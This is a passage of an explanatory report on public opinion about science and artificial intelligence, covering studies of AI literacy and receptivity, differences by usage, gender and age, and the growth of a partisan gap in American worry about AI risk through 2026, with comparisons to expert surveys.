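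On every issue, people who trusted the scientific community more were more likely to accept its findings, but trust did not narrow or widen the political gaps. The research on factual beliefs described earlier found much the same. Trust and politics seem to affect opinion separately.

In a Carnegie Mellon University release, Fischhoff called the correlations troubling and added, "We can only speculate about the underlying causes." Researchers have also concentrated on climate change, evolution and vaccines, which are well known because people disagree about them. Results from these few issues may make education seem to divide people more often than it does.

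### The most confident opponents

Genetically modified food did not divide Americans by party, but many people strongly oppose it. In *Extreme opponents of genetically modified foods know the least* (2019), Fernbach, Light and colleagues found that the strongest opponents knew the least about science and genetics but thought they understood the subject best.

Fernbach and colleagues asked more than 2,000 adults in the United States and Europe how well they understood genetically modified food and then gave them a science test, according to CU Boulder's *Genetically modified food opponents know less than they think, research finds* (2019). The test consisted of statements such as "All plants and animals have DNA". The surer participants were of an answer, the more points they gained if it was right or lost if it was wrong. This scoring could make opponents look ignorant merely because they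 were confident, so the researchers also marked each answer as simply right or wrong.

People who thought they knew more usually did, except among the strongest opponents, where those who thought they knew more usually knew less. Extreme opposition went with a lack of knowledge, as the deficit model predicts, but people who think they already understand a subject have little reason to listen to explanations of it.

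More than 90% of participants reported some opposition to genetically modified food, according to Washington University in St. Louis' *Foes of genetically modified foods know less than they think, study finds* (2019). The study therefore mostly compares strong opponents with mild ones. A science quiz also can't test every reason for opposing the technology. Someone who knows that plants have DNA may still object to a few companies owning the seeds.

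The pattern also appeared for gene therapy, but not for climate change. The researchers suspected that climate opinion had become so political that it depended more on the groups people belonged to than on what they knew.

For AI, the clearest evidence of overconfidence is about users, not opponents. In the Rutgers survey, daily users were much more confident than the average participant but scored almost the same on the test.

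### Why people who know less may want AI more

In seven studies, Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025), in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, found that people who scored lower on tests of AI knowledge were generally more receptive to AI, meaning more willing to use it or to have it do things for them. Most people expect the opposite. When the researchers asked 36 senior executives at a European insurance company which customers they would target for AI products, all 36 chose the better informed.

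In one study, 1,006 people chosen to resemble the US population took a 25-question test. They then rated whether they would prefer a human or an AI to do five things, such as designing a business plan or thinking up a funny story, on a scale from 1 (definitely the human) to 7 (definitely the AI). On average, their ratings were 0.10 points lower for each extra correct answer, or about one point lower for every ten.

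Tully and colleagues attribute this to a sense of magic. People who don't know how a program could predict whether a joke is funny may suppose that it has something like a sense of humour and feel awe, while those who know that it matches patterns in data are less impressed. People with lower scores in the study agreed more with statements such as "Artificial intelligence seems like wizardry", which partly accounted for their greater willingness to let AI do the work.

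If the explanation is right, the effect should disappear for jobs that don't seem to need human qualities. The researchers checked this with another 1,006 people, who took a 17-question test. One group considered ten jobs that seem to need human qualities, such as writing an opinionated editorial. The other considered ten jobs from the same fields that don't, such as checking facts for a news outlet. Each extra correct answer went with a preference for AI that was 0.12 points weaker in the first group and 0.08 points stronger in the second.

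A good opinion of AI did not explain why people with lower scores were more receptive to it. In a study of 1,000 people, those with lower scores were slightly more receptive to AI even though they rated it as less capable and were more afraid of its effect on humanity. In a follow-up to another study, people with lower scores also rated its use as less ethical.

These findings do not show that teaching people about AI would make them want it less, since the researchers measured literacy and did not change it. They also measured how magical AI seemed to people in the same survey as the preference for AI, so people who like AI for other reasons may describe it in grander terms.

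Carelessness could produce a similar pattern. People who click at random do badly on a test, and their ratings average out near the middle of the scale. Their answers would look like enthusiasm for AI if most people want a human to write the editorial, and like reluctance if most people want AI to check the facts. But carelessness can't explain everything. The researchers used attention checks, and in a study of 401 people the link between low AI literacy and frequent use remained after they controlled for scores on a general knowledge quiz, which careless people would also fail.

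The comparison between countries is the least convincing part. Across 27 countries, people were less receptive to AI where there was more AI talent, as measured by an index that counts things like AI job titles and online programming activity. This index is a poor measure of what the average citizen knows. The difference also shrank from 8.8 points to 5.3 when the researchers accounted for each country's level of development.

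### What users and non-users expect

Surveys that compare people by how much they use AI seem to contradict Tully and colleagues, because users are usually more favourable towards it. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives figures from two surveys of American adults, one of 1,330 people in February and March 2026 and one of 1,320 in June and July. Heavy users had used AI many times or almost every day in the past month, and light users between once and a few times. The table shows the percentage who expected AI to have a positive effect over the next ten years, then the percentage who expected a negative one. The figures for medical research are from the first survey and the rest from the second.

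| Expected effect of AI on | Non-users | Light users | Heavy users |
|---|---|---|---|
| The United States overall | 9 / 54 | 14 / 40 | 29 / 29 |
| Medical research | 31 / 27 | 52 / 17 | 72 / 10 |
| Education and skills | 14 / 49 | 23 / 42 | 44 / 31 |
| Jobs | 7 / 58 | 10 / 59 | 16 / 57 |
| Privacy and data security | 6 / 68 | 6 / 69 | 7 / 69 |

Heavy users were much more hopeful about medicine, education and the country as a whole. All three groups were similarly pessimistic about jobs and privacy. The second survey included only 253 non-users, so their figures could be off by about 8 points, which is too little to explain the largest gaps.

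Heavy users had a better opinion of AI than non-users but agreed with each other less. The chance that one of two randomly chosen heavy users expects AI to have a positive effect on the country and the other a negative one is 2 × 0.29 × 0.29, or 17%. For two non-users it is 2 × 0.09 × 0.54, or 10%, because most non-users expected harm. Medical research was an exception, with a slightly lower chance for heavy users (14%) than for non-users (17%).

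Pew's survey from February 2026 shows something similar for how much people had heard about AI. Gottfried and colleagues found that 20% of people who had heard a lot about AI expected it to be good for society and 39% expected it to be bad. Among people who had heard a little, the figures were 13% and 41%. The share who weren't sure was 8% in the first group and 16% in the second. So people who had heard more were more likely to have an opinion, and somewhat more of them were optimists, but the share of pessimists was almost the same in both groups.

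In the Annenberg surveys, opposition to building data centres nearby rose from 49% to 61% in about four months. The increase was 11 or 12 points among non-users, light users and heavy users alike, so it had little to do with experience of AI. During the same months, the share of respondents expecting AI to harm the country hardly changed.

### How both results can be true

Part of the contradiction comes from treating use as knowledge. Neither the Rutgers survey nor Searchlight's found that frequent users knew much more than other people, so frequent users can tend to like AI while people who know more about it tend to want it less.

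Self-rated knowledge adds to the confusion because daily users are more confident that they understand AI. A poll that asks people how well they understand AI will therefore partly measure use, and will find that the "informed" are favourable, while a poll that tests their knowledge may not. The same problem affects the older finding that people familiar with nanotechnology liked it more, because familiarity was measured by how much they said they had heard about it.

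The surveys also measure different things. A student may want a chatbot to write an essay and also think that chatbots are bad for education. Tully and colleagues found that people with more AI knowledge judged AI more capable and more ethical, and feared it less, which agrees with the surveys of users. They were less favourable only when asked whether they wanted AI to do certain jobs, mostly ones that seem to need a human.

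People's opinions of AI also affect whether they use it. Gottfried and colleagues asked Americans who don't use chatbots why not. Six in ten said lack of interest was a major reason, and concerns about privacy and accuracy came next. Fewer than a third said not knowing how to use them was a major reason. Some non-users therefore stayed away from AI because they already disliked it.

Answers about medical research suggest the same. Heavy users were 41 points more likely than non-users to expect AI to have a good effect on it, although most have never seen AI help to discover a drug and so have no more direct evidence than non-users do. A general liking for technology, or for the companies that make it, would explain this gap better than anything they had learned from a chatbot.

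Both use of AI and expectations of it vary with income. Among Pew's respondents, 66% of those with upper incomes used chatbots, compared with 41% of those with lower incomes. Semafor reported a poll by Ipsos and the liberal group Groundwork Collaborative in which four in ten workers earning $100,000 or more expected AI to make their jobs better, compared with 19% of those earning under $50,000. A well-paid manager and a warehouse worker may both be right about what AI will do for them, and the manager is also more likely to use it.

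The measured link between using AI and opinions about it depends heavily on the question asked. In *Peeling the AI Anxiety Onion*, by the Economic Innovation Group, a US policy organisation, workers who don't use AI were 31 percentage points more likely than workers who do to call it a threat to jobs. In Annenberg's second survey, which covered all adults and asked about AI's effect on jobs over ten years, non-users and heavy users were one point apart. The Economic Innovation Group suggested that using AI might work like exposure therapy, because users see its limits. But it also found large differences in views of AI between workers who were pessimistic about things unrelated to AI, such as whether society values hard work, and workers who weren't.

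Surveys repeated over time avoid some of these problems, and they give little support to the idea that exposure makes people more favorable to AI. Lermann Henestrosa and Kimmerle (2024), in *Understanding and Perception of Automated Text Generation among the Public*, surveyed about 1,000 German adults in March 2022, before ChatGPT existed, and another 1,000 in the summer of 2023. Most attitudes barely changed, and people preferred human authors on a wide range of topics. Many Germans had probably not yet tried ChatGPT by then. Chatbot use has since grown a great deal in the United States, but Gallup (2026) found that after improving for two years, attitudes to AI became less favorable in 2026, most of all among young adults.

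A better test would follow the same people and check whether those who start using AI come to like it more than those who don't. Annenberg interviewed 1,241 people in both of its surveys, so its data could begin to answer this, but its published tables report changes in use and opinion separately.

### Different tools, different evidence

Even if using AI changes people's minds, it doesn't have to make them agree, because their experiences of it differ widely. Gottfried and colleagues found that 44% of American adults use ChatGPT and about a quarter use Google's Gemini, while one in ten or fewer use Claude or Grok. Six in ten read the AI summaries that appear above search results, while half use chatbots. Some people therefore know AI mainly through search summaries.

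People also use AI for different tasks. About four in ten adults use chatbots to look for information, 38% of employed adults use them at work, and one in ten adults use them for emotional support. A programmer who works with a powerful model for several hours a day learns something about what AI can do that a person who skims search summaries can't. The person skimming summaries may see more of AI's mistakes, or may not notice them.

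Suppose a chatbot answers 95% of cooking questions correctly but only 70% of questions about local planning law. A cook and a planning lawyer each check 50 answers in their own field. The cook finds two or three mistakes and the lawyer finds about 15. If each honestly judges AI as a whole from those answers, they will disagree. Checking another 500 answers each would only make them surer of different figures. They would agree only if they also checked each other's questions, or stopped generalising from cooking or law to AI as a whole.

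Experience is also better evidence for some questions than others. In Pew's survey, 30% of adults said that chatbots help their productivity and 5% said that they hurt it. About half of adults use chatbots, so roughly six in ten users must have felt a benefit. But feeling more productive is little evidence of whether employers will need fewer people or what a company will do with its customers' data. This may be why heavy users are as worried as everyone else about jobs and privacy.

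People also differ in when they used AI. Tully and colleagues showed students a sample essay from an early version of ChatGPT, and predicted that AI's appeal to people who find it magical would matter less once its capability outweighed that appeal. Someone who gave up on chatbots after a bad answer in 2023 is judging a product that has since been replaced.

### Men, women and the young

Women are more negative about AI than men, and differences in use no longer explain much of this. In 2024, men were 11 percentage points more likely than women to use chatbots. By February 2026, Gottfried and colleagues found almost no gap (50% of men and 47% of women), though more men used them daily (27% to 20%). Yet men were twice as likely as women to expect AI to be good for society (22% to 11%). Men were about evenly split on whether AI would help or harm them personally, while women were about twice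 as likely to expect harm as benefit (33% to 17%).

Men were also more likely to say they had heard a lot about AI (55% to 41%) and that chatbots made them more productive (35% to 25%). Men may have had better experiences, or they may be readier to claim knowledge and success. Pew finds the same gender difference among AI experts, so a lack of knowledge probably doesn't explain all of it. In Nikolova and Angrisani's experiment, women trusted a medical AI less than men did, which also suggests that women's attitudes reflect something about the technology and not only how much they use it.

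Age differences are harder to reconcile with the idea that using AI makes people approve of it. Adults under 30 are nearly three times as likely as those over 65 to use chatbots (66% to 23%), but 48% of them expect AI to be bad for society, compared with 35% of the older group. Part of this gap arises because older people are more often unsure (21% to 8%). Among those who gave a definite answer, 52% of the younger group and 44% of the older expected harm.

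Heavy users of AI are generally more hopeful about it than light users, yet young people use it more than old people and are less hopeful. Both findings can be true because heavy users can be more hopeful than light users of the same age, even if young people as a whole are less hopeful than old people. Asian Americans, by contrast, are more likely than other groups to use chatbots (70%) and are the only racial or ethnic group in which more people expect AI to benefit them than to harm them (41% to 20%). Pew's figures for Asian Americans cover only English speakers.

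Young people may have more to lose. In Annenberg's second survey, 69% of adults under 30 expected AI to harm jobs and 67% expected it to harm the environment, compared with 50% and 35% of those over 65. Young people's worry about work is partly for others. In the first survey, 29% of people under 30 feared that AI would cost them their own job or hours, compared with 44% of people aged 30 to 49. Their experience with AI may also contribute. In a Pew survey, 25% of adults under 30 said chatbots help their creativity and 20% said chatbots hurt it, while older groups were more clearly positive.

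The share of adults under 30 who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 61% in 2024 to 73% in June 2026, while the share among people over 65 rose from 58% to 63% (Pew Research Center, 2026). Young adults had more experience with AI than older people throughout this period, so their growing pessimism is evidence against the simplest version of the deficit model, in which people grow more comfortable with a technology as they get to know it.

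### Four ideas of who gains and who loses

Surveys that ask only whether people like AI miss differences in what they think it will do. In November 2023, the political scientists Sophie Borwein, Beatrice Magistro and colleagues surveyed 6,056 Americans and Canadians for *The Potential for Political Backlash Against AI* (published in a journal in 2026 under a longer title). They asked about specific effects, such as whether AI would replace workers or make them more useful, and whether it would raise or lower wages and prices.

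They then applied latent class analysis, which assumes the population contains a few hidden types of people, each with its own typical set of answers. The method uses everyone's answers to estimate what the types are and how likely each person is to belong to each one. Two people of the same type may differ in age, job and education. Researchers choose how many types to look for and what to call them, so the result is a useful simplification and does not show that people naturally fall into four groups.

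*Mapping the Mindsets* (Magistro, 2026) describes four groups. "Complementers" think AI will help workers do their jobs, "Substituters" think it will do the jobs instead, "Skeptics" doubt that it will have the effects people predict, and "Uncertains" don't know what to expect. Only the Uncertains seem to fit what the deficit model would predict of people who know little. The other three groups have coherent stories about the economy that lead to different conclusions.

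Substituters were also more likely to support taxes on automation, heavy regulation of AI and limits on immigration. Dolan (2026), in *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence*, explains that people who saw AI as a threat preferred measures that delay job losses, while optimists preferred ones that help workers adapt, such as retraining. Beliefs about AI may shape these preferences, since there is little point in training someone for a job that a machine will soon do. But policy views may also shape beliefs about AI, since someone who already wants the government to protect jobs from imports and immigrants has a reason to see AI as another threat. The beliefs also followed party lines, which fits either explanation.

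People's positions in life also seem to affect their views of AI. *Causal Beliefs about the Economic Effects of AI* compares the answers of 1,100 local politicians in Canada and 5,510 of their constituents to similar questions. Politicians most often thought that AI would help workers, and favoured long-term policies. Constituents were more likely to think that it would replace workers, and wanted protection from harm in the short term. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for the make-up of the two groups. Few local politicians can check a claim about what AI will do to the labour market, so this was mostly a disagreement between non-experts.

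The four types come from a single survey taken a year after ChatGPT appeared, and no one yet knows how many people have changed type since. Magistro plans to find out with four more surveys of 2,000 Americans each over 18 months, according to the Russell Sage Foundation's *Tracking Americans’ Causal Beliefs about A.I. in the Workplace*. If each survey questions new people, the surveys will show whether Substituters are becoming more common, but not whether the new Substituters used to be Uncertains who tried AI at work or Complementers who lost their jobs.

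## Political identity in polls about AI, 2021 to 2026

Americans' disagreements about climate change mostly follow party lines, but for years their disagreements about AI did not. In October 2025, a study of 16 worries about AI, reported by Travis M. for the website Clearer Thinking, found that political alignment had no significant effect on how worried people were overall. By September 2026, Democrats were more than 20 percentage points more likely than Republicans to call AI's risks very serious, or to think AI was developing too fast. Pollsters had been asking some of the same questions for years, so the timing of the change can help show what caused it.

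### Learning a side from leaders

An elite cue is a position that followers adopt from a party leader or other prominent figure. The political scientist John Zaller built a theory of public opinion around such cues in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992). He argued that most people don't have finished opinions. They pick up arguments from politicians and the news, reject some of them, and answer a pollster with whatever comes to mind. To reject an argument because it comes from the other side, a person has to know which side it comes from. People who follow politics closely hear many more arguments than people who ignore it, and can recognise the ones that come from the other side.

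If the leaders of both parties agree, attentive people in both parties should move toward the shared position. If the leaders disagree, attentive people should move apart, and inattentive people should change less. Zaller's main example was the Vietnam War. While leaders of both parties backed the war, the most politically aware people supported it most strongly, among liberals and conservatives alike. After prominent liberals turned against it, the most aware liberals did too, while aware conservatives mostly kept supporting it.

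People may share their party's view because they adopted it from the party or because they chose the party for its views. Gabriel Lenz tried to separate these explanations in *Follow the Leader?* (2012), using repeated surveys of the same people. During the 2000 presidential campaign, George W. Bush proposed letting workers invest some of their Social Security (state pension) contributions in the stock market, and Al Gore opposed it. Voters who learned where the candidates stood tended to adopt the position of the candidate they already preferred. Few switched candidates because of their view on the proposal.

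The theory implies that party gaps on AI should be small and unsteady until leaders take opposite sides and people notice. The gaps should then be widest on the questions leaders argue about and among people who follow politics. The people whose answers change should be those who already belonged to a party, not newcomers who joined because of AI.

### A gap that changed sides

The Pew Research Center has asked Americans since 2021 whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them feel more concerned or more excited. Republicans were at first more concerned than Democrats, when Joe Biden was president. In June 2025, five months into Donald Trump's second term, the parties were about equally concerned, at 50% and 51%.

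YouGov has repeated a narrower question, about the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about this in 2023. In September 2026, 61% of liberals and 44% of conservatives were concerned.

Liberals went from 3 points below conservatives to 17 points above them, so the gap moved by 20 points. Some of that could be chance, because another sample would have given slightly different percentages. The standard error measures how large such differences typically are, and it depends on how many people are in each group. A poll by CBS News (2026) in May counted 556 liberals and 643 conservatives among 2,059 adults. A YouGov poll of the usual size, about 1,100 people, would therefore have roughly 300 liberals and 340 conservatives. With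 300 in each group in both years, the standard error of the 20-point change is

√(0.42 × 0.58/300 + 0.45 × 0.55/300 + 0.61 × 0.39/300 + 0.44 × 0.56/300) = 0.057,

or 5.7 points. Pollsters also weight their samples, counting some people's answers more than others' so that the whole resembles the population, which makes the results less precise. If YouGov's weights varied as much as they did in its poll of April 2026, the standard error rises to about 7.3 points. The real change could then plausibly be as small as 6 points or as large as 34. It is unlikely to be zero, though YouGov could have reported many other splits, and the most striking of many comparisons often owes something to luck.

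Almost all the change was among liberals, whose concern rose by 19 points, while conservatives' concern fell by one. Concern nationally had dipped and then recovered. It was 46% in two YouGov polls in April 2023 and about 43% in a November 2023 poll of 1,989 adults (YouGov, 2023). It rose from 37% in March 2025 to 43% in June 2025 (YouGov, 2025).

The last poll before September with a political breakdown shows only a small gap. At the start of April 2026, YouGov (2026) found that 52% of Democrats, 48% of Republicans and 38% of independents were concerned about AI ending humanity. The 4-point gap between the 362 Democrats and 309 Republicans who answered is smaller than its standard error of about 5. This party gap may understate the gap between liberals and conservatives, since each party also contains moderates. If the two kinds of gap are comparable, the gap grew by 13 points in about five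 months, with a standard error of 7. That fits either a sudden split or a slower one that the April poll happened to miss. In another 2026 YouGov survey, which asked about "a technology" ending the human race without naming AI, Democrats were already 9 points more concerned than Republicans (46% to 37%).

Opinion on this question can also shift a great deal without prompting from party leaders. In April 2023, 60% of adults under 30 were concerned that AI could end humanity, compared with 30% of those aged 65 and over. By April 2026, the figures were 43% and 44%. The 30-point gap had vanished, a bigger change than the one between liberals and conservatives. No politician had told young people to worry less or older people to worry more, so a large change in the gap between two groups is not in itself a sign of elite cues. Perhaps young people got used to chatbots while older people were still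 discovering them, though that would be odd when young adults were growing gloomier about AI and jobs.

### What party leaders said

Trump gave Republicans an early cue when he revoked Biden's executive order on AI safety on his first day back in office in January 2025. By the end of that year, the parties in Congress also openly disagreed about whether the federal government should stop states from passing their own AI laws. In a poll question that December, the progressive advocacy group Demand Progress (2025) said that Republicans wanted to put the ban on state laws into the annual defence bill, arguing that AI progress was essential to national security, and that Democrats opposed it. The cue was not perfectly clear, because some prominent Republicans, including Senator Josh Hawley, also objected.

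Much of the public seems to have missed the argument. When YouGov asked about blocking state laws in April 2026, 31% supported it, 40% opposed it and 30% weren't sure. People also hadn't learned to associate AI with one party. In a report on the midterm elections, Pew Research Center (2026) found that 51% of adults agreed with neither party on AI policy, while on crime 43% agreed with Republicans and 29% with Democrats. Since few voters in The Argument's poll ranked AI among their top issues, politicians had little to gain by making their positions better known.

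Republicans already liked AI more than other people did. *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* (Balara, 2026) reports a Fox News poll of 1,001 registered voters in mid-April 2026, in which 53% of Republicans had a favourable opinion of AI and 61% of Democrats had an unfavourable one. Independents were at least as negative as Democrats, at 64%. If Democratic warnings had made AI a partisan issue, independents, who have no party leader to follow, should have fallen somewhere between the parties. Enthusiasm from a Republican president is one possible reason Republicans were more favourable. Those who identified with Trump's MAGA movement were only slightly more favourable than Republicans overall, at 57%.

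### September 2026

In September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. He warned that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor its rival OpenAI was acting responsibly. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), personally estimated the chance of extinction within a decade at above 10%, but judged current models to be low-risk. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organisation, reported both in its newsletter that month.

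The warnings soon led to a policy dispute. Landymore (2026) reports in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged the leading American AI companies in an essay to cooperate on slowing down. Elon Musk and Sam Altman, who run two of those companies, endorsed it. Trump rejected the idea because he feared that China would gain an advantage, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). The question of slowing AI down was simpler than the question of whether Congress should overrule state laws, and the president had now taken a clear position on it.

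In a Politico survey of more than 2,000 adults, about two thirds saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity. Landymore puts the share at 70% among people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 and 60% among people who voted for Trump. The 17% who were almost certain that AI could wipe out humanity included equal shares of both groups. They were further apart on policy, with 58% of Harris voters and 44% of Trump voters agreeing that companies should pause development. Another 40% of Trump voters wanted companies to keep building powerful AI for its benefits.

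CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published on September 18, found that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people but wanted to slow development rather than stop it. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reported that 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious in an Economist/YouGov poll taken from September 18 to 21. This was one of the widest party gaps of the year.

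The following week, AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, surveyed 2,140 adults. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% held this view, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. Only 8% said AI was developing too slowly. A majority of Republicans therefore disagreed with their president's impatience, or at least with the reason he gave for it.

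A comparison with an earlier poll suggests that the 64% was not a response to the warnings. In March 2026, Blue Rose Research (2026) found that 57% of 6,594 people thought AI was moving too fast, 26% thought the pace was right, 2% thought it was too slow and 15% weren't sure. AP-NORC's three answers add up to 99%, so almost nobody in its results was unsure. Among people who gave a definite answer, 67% said too fast in March and 65% in September. The two organisations used different wording and different kinds of sample, so the share could have risen by several points without this comparison showing it.

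Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on September 30, also found that 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Yet the share who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, 53%, had hardly changed since March. People can become more worried about a distant catastrophe without changing their opinion of AI in their own lives. More respondents feared people using AI to harm humanity (52%) than AI agents doing so by themselves (33%), although the news had been full of warnings about agents.

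### Shared worries and partisan ones

The party gap depends heavily on the question. The table shows polls from late 2025 to September 2026. For the two Politico questions, the columns show Harris voters and Trump voters.

| Question | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The risks of AI are very serious (Economist/YouGov, September) | 53% | 29% | 24 |
| AI is developing too fast (AP-NORC, September) | 76% | 54% | 22 |
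| Companies should pause development (Politico, September) | 58% | 44% | 14 |
| Little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI (Pew, February) | 74% | 61% | 13 |
| At least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity (Politico, September) | 70% | 60% | 10 |
| Job losses among greatest fears about AI (Anthropic, late 2025) | 67% | 62% | 5 |
| Concerned about AI ending the human race (YouGov, April) | 52% | 48% | 4 |

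Four of the five widest gaps come from September, after Trump and the company heads had taken opposite sides on slowing down. This is roughly what the theory of elite cues predicts. But the September polls also used different questions from the earlier ones, so the comparison is imprecise.

The figure on jobs comes from a survey by Anthropic, which has an obvious interest in the subject. YouGov questioned 51,993 people for it in November and December 2025, according to The Decoder's *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs*. Job loss was the most common fear in both parties. Other polls have also found agreement between the parties about work and regulation. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's survey of February and March 2026, 65% said the government had done too little to regulate AI, including majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans. That February, YouGov (2026)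 found Republicans more hopeful than Democrats about AI's effect on the economy, but in every group more people expected harm than benefit.

In AP-NORC's September poll, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. Democrats and Republicans gave similar answers on both, and on promoting innovation. Republicans gave more weight to competing with China and growing the economy, and Democrats to limiting environmental damage. Trump cited competition with China as a reason not to slow down AI, so Republicans may have learned to value it from him. But the parties disagree about the environment on almost every subject, and people can apply their existing views on power stations to AI without a political cue.

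The size of a partisan gap can depend on which answers the pollster counts. In YouGov's April 2026 poll, 54% of Democrats but only 34% of Republicans were very concerned about AI concentrating power in technology companies. Another 18% of Democrats and 34% of Republicans were somewhat concerned. Counting both answers brings the totals to 72% and 68%, which shrinks the gap from 20 points to 4. On the replacement of human jobs, the gap shrinks from 17 points to 2. Members of both parties were about equally likely to be concerned about these issues, but Democrats were more likely to be very concerned. The 24-point gap in the Economist/YouGov poll counts only people who called the risks very serious, so it may exaggerate the disagreement in the same way.

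The answers a poll offers also affect its results. Fox News found that voters preferred Democrats to Republicans on handling AI by 51% to 46%, a gap within the margin of error. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more, 21% trusted the Republicans more and 39% said neither party could do a good job. Fox's two figures add up to 97%, so almost everyone chose a party. Many of them probably had no view on which party was better at handling AI and named the one they preferred in general.

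Wording is less likely to explain the change in answers to YouGov's extinction question, because YouGov asked much the same thing each time. It also tested the question in 2023, after critics complained that earlier questions in the same poll had primed people to worry. For the test, YouGov dropped a question about AI surpassing human intelligence, moved one about pausing AI research to later in the poll, and listed AI alongside eight other possible causes of extinction. The result was 46% both before and after these changes. The question therefore seems fairly robust to context for the public as a whole, though a change of context could still affect liberals and conservatives differently.

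### Why liberals became more worried

Elite cues fit the dates of the party gap reasonably well, but they don't easily explain who moved. Trump took the clearest position of any politician, so Lenz's findings would lead one to expect conservatives to follow him and become less worried. Instead, their worry stayed the same, while worry among liberals rose by 19 points. Liberals may have reacted against Trump. In *Polarizing Cues* (2012), the political scientist Stephen Nicholson found that learning a leader's position pushed supporters of the opposing party away from it but did not persuade the leader's own supporters. Another possibility is that news about AI was making everyone more anxious, and Trump's confidence kept conservatives from moving with the rest. A poll that records only the result can't show whether he held conservatives back or nothing was pushing them to worry more.

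Conservatives may also have heard less of the news, since those in Engagious' focus groups took catastrophic risks seriously once they learned of the OpenAI break-in. The size of the gap gives a rough check. About a third of the liberals who were not concerned in 2023 (a net 19 of every 58) had become concerned by September 2026. If conservatives had heard half as many warnings and reacted in the same way, about a sixth of the 55% who were not concerned would have changed their minds, raising concern from 45% to 54%. The actual figure was 44%. The 10-point shortfall is nearly twice its standard error, so unequal exposure to the news can explain the gap alone only if conservatives heard very little of it.

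A better test would compare conservatives who follow politics closely with those who don't. If unequal exposure to the news is the cause, the attentive conservatives should be more worried, because they have heard more warnings. If Trump's cue is the cause, they should be less worried, because they know what he thinks. Pollsters often ask how closely people follow politics, so they could run this comparison on surveys like those from September.

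People may also worry more about AI when they distrust whoever governs it. In 2024, with Biden in office, Pew found that 70% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively. By February 2026, with Trump in office, the figures were 61% and 74%, according to Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026). A Democrat who thinks Trump governs badly has a reason to expect that he will govern AI badly, and so to think AI more dangerous while he is president, without copying any leader's opinion of AI. The same reasoning would explain why Republicans were the more concerned party under Biden, when neither party's leaders had made much of the issue.

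This explanation also covers why the parties' answers to Pew's general question had evened out by June 2025, before the fight over state laws. It explains opinions of companies less well, because the companies don't change with the president. In 2024, 60% of Republicans and 59% of Democrats had little or no confidence in US companies to develop AI responsibly. In 2026, 53% of Republicans and 65% of Democrats said so. Democrats may have come to see the companies as allies of the government after several technology executives attended Trump's inauguration. Where the executives sat would then have been a kind of elite cue, even though it wasn't a statement about AI.

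Gallup found that the share of Republicans who trust businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 41% in 2025 to 35% in 2026. They were still the most trusting political group, but their trust fell the most. The drop suggests that Republicans were not simply taking their opinion of AI from an enthusiastic president.

Elite cues and distrust of the government are hard to separate as explanations while the same person is president and party leader. They would lead to different results if a Democratic president took office and kept Trump's AI policy. Distrust of the government would make Republicans the more worried party again, but cues from Trump would keep them calm if he still led the party and favoured fast development.

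The last rival explanation is that liberals kept the same views, but different people now call themselves liberal. Trump's second term may have led some worried moderates to adopt the label. If concern among those who were liberals in 2023 had stayed at 42%, and every newcomer was concerned, newcomers would have to make up a third of liberals in 2026 to explain the whole rise to 61%. If 70% of newcomers were concerned, still far above the national average, they would have to make up two thirds. A change in who counts as liberal may have added a few points, but most of the rise must have another cause.

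Surveys like those Lenz used would settle this, because they record a person's politics before the person's opinion changes. A third round of Annenberg's survey, with the same people as the first two, would show whether those who became more worried after September were already liberal before it.

### Other countries

Polls abroad can help separate the effects of American party politics from those of events that everyone heard about. In the week of the September warnings, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* found the British public growing more anxious too. Trump doesn't lead a British party, so the news itself probably had some effect. But a national figure can't show whether worry rose among both Labour and Conservative voters. If British voters of all parties became more worried while American conservatives did not, American politics would be the most likely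 reason.

Views of AI differ more between some countries than between the parties in any American poll of 2026. *How People Around the World View AI*, a Pew survey of 25 countries published in October 2025, found that about half of adults in the United States and Italy were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, compared with 16% in South Korea, a gap of more than 30 points. National differences in experience of technology, trust in institutions and hopes for the economy could all contribute to this gap. So could differences in how readily people choose a middle answer in surveys, such as "equally concerned and excited".

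Ideology made no significant difference in Battiston and colleagues' three-country experiment, but it took place in late 2024, when AI was not yet a clear partisan issue even in the United States.

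## What AI experts believe and whether the public trusts them

Few non-experts talk to AI researchers, but many have read headlines saying that experts are hopeful about AI, or that experts fear it will kill everyone. Both kinds of headline come from real surveys. The results differ partly because survey researchers asked different questions and defined "expert" differently.

### Two comparisons with the public

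The best-known comparison of public and expert views is the Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Pew surveyed 5,410 American adults and 1,013 experts between August and October 2024. The experts were U.S. residents who had written papers for, or spoken at, at least one of 21 AI conferences in the previous two years. Some of the conferences dealt with business, policy or ethics, so the group was not limited to engineers. Pew warned that the sample did not represent everyone who works on AI.

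Wiblin gave the figures on concern about job losses and on important decisions when he interviewed Pew's Eileen Yam for 80,000 Hours.

| Question | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years | 56% | 17% |
| AI will benefit them personally | 76% | 24% |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years | 39% | 64% |
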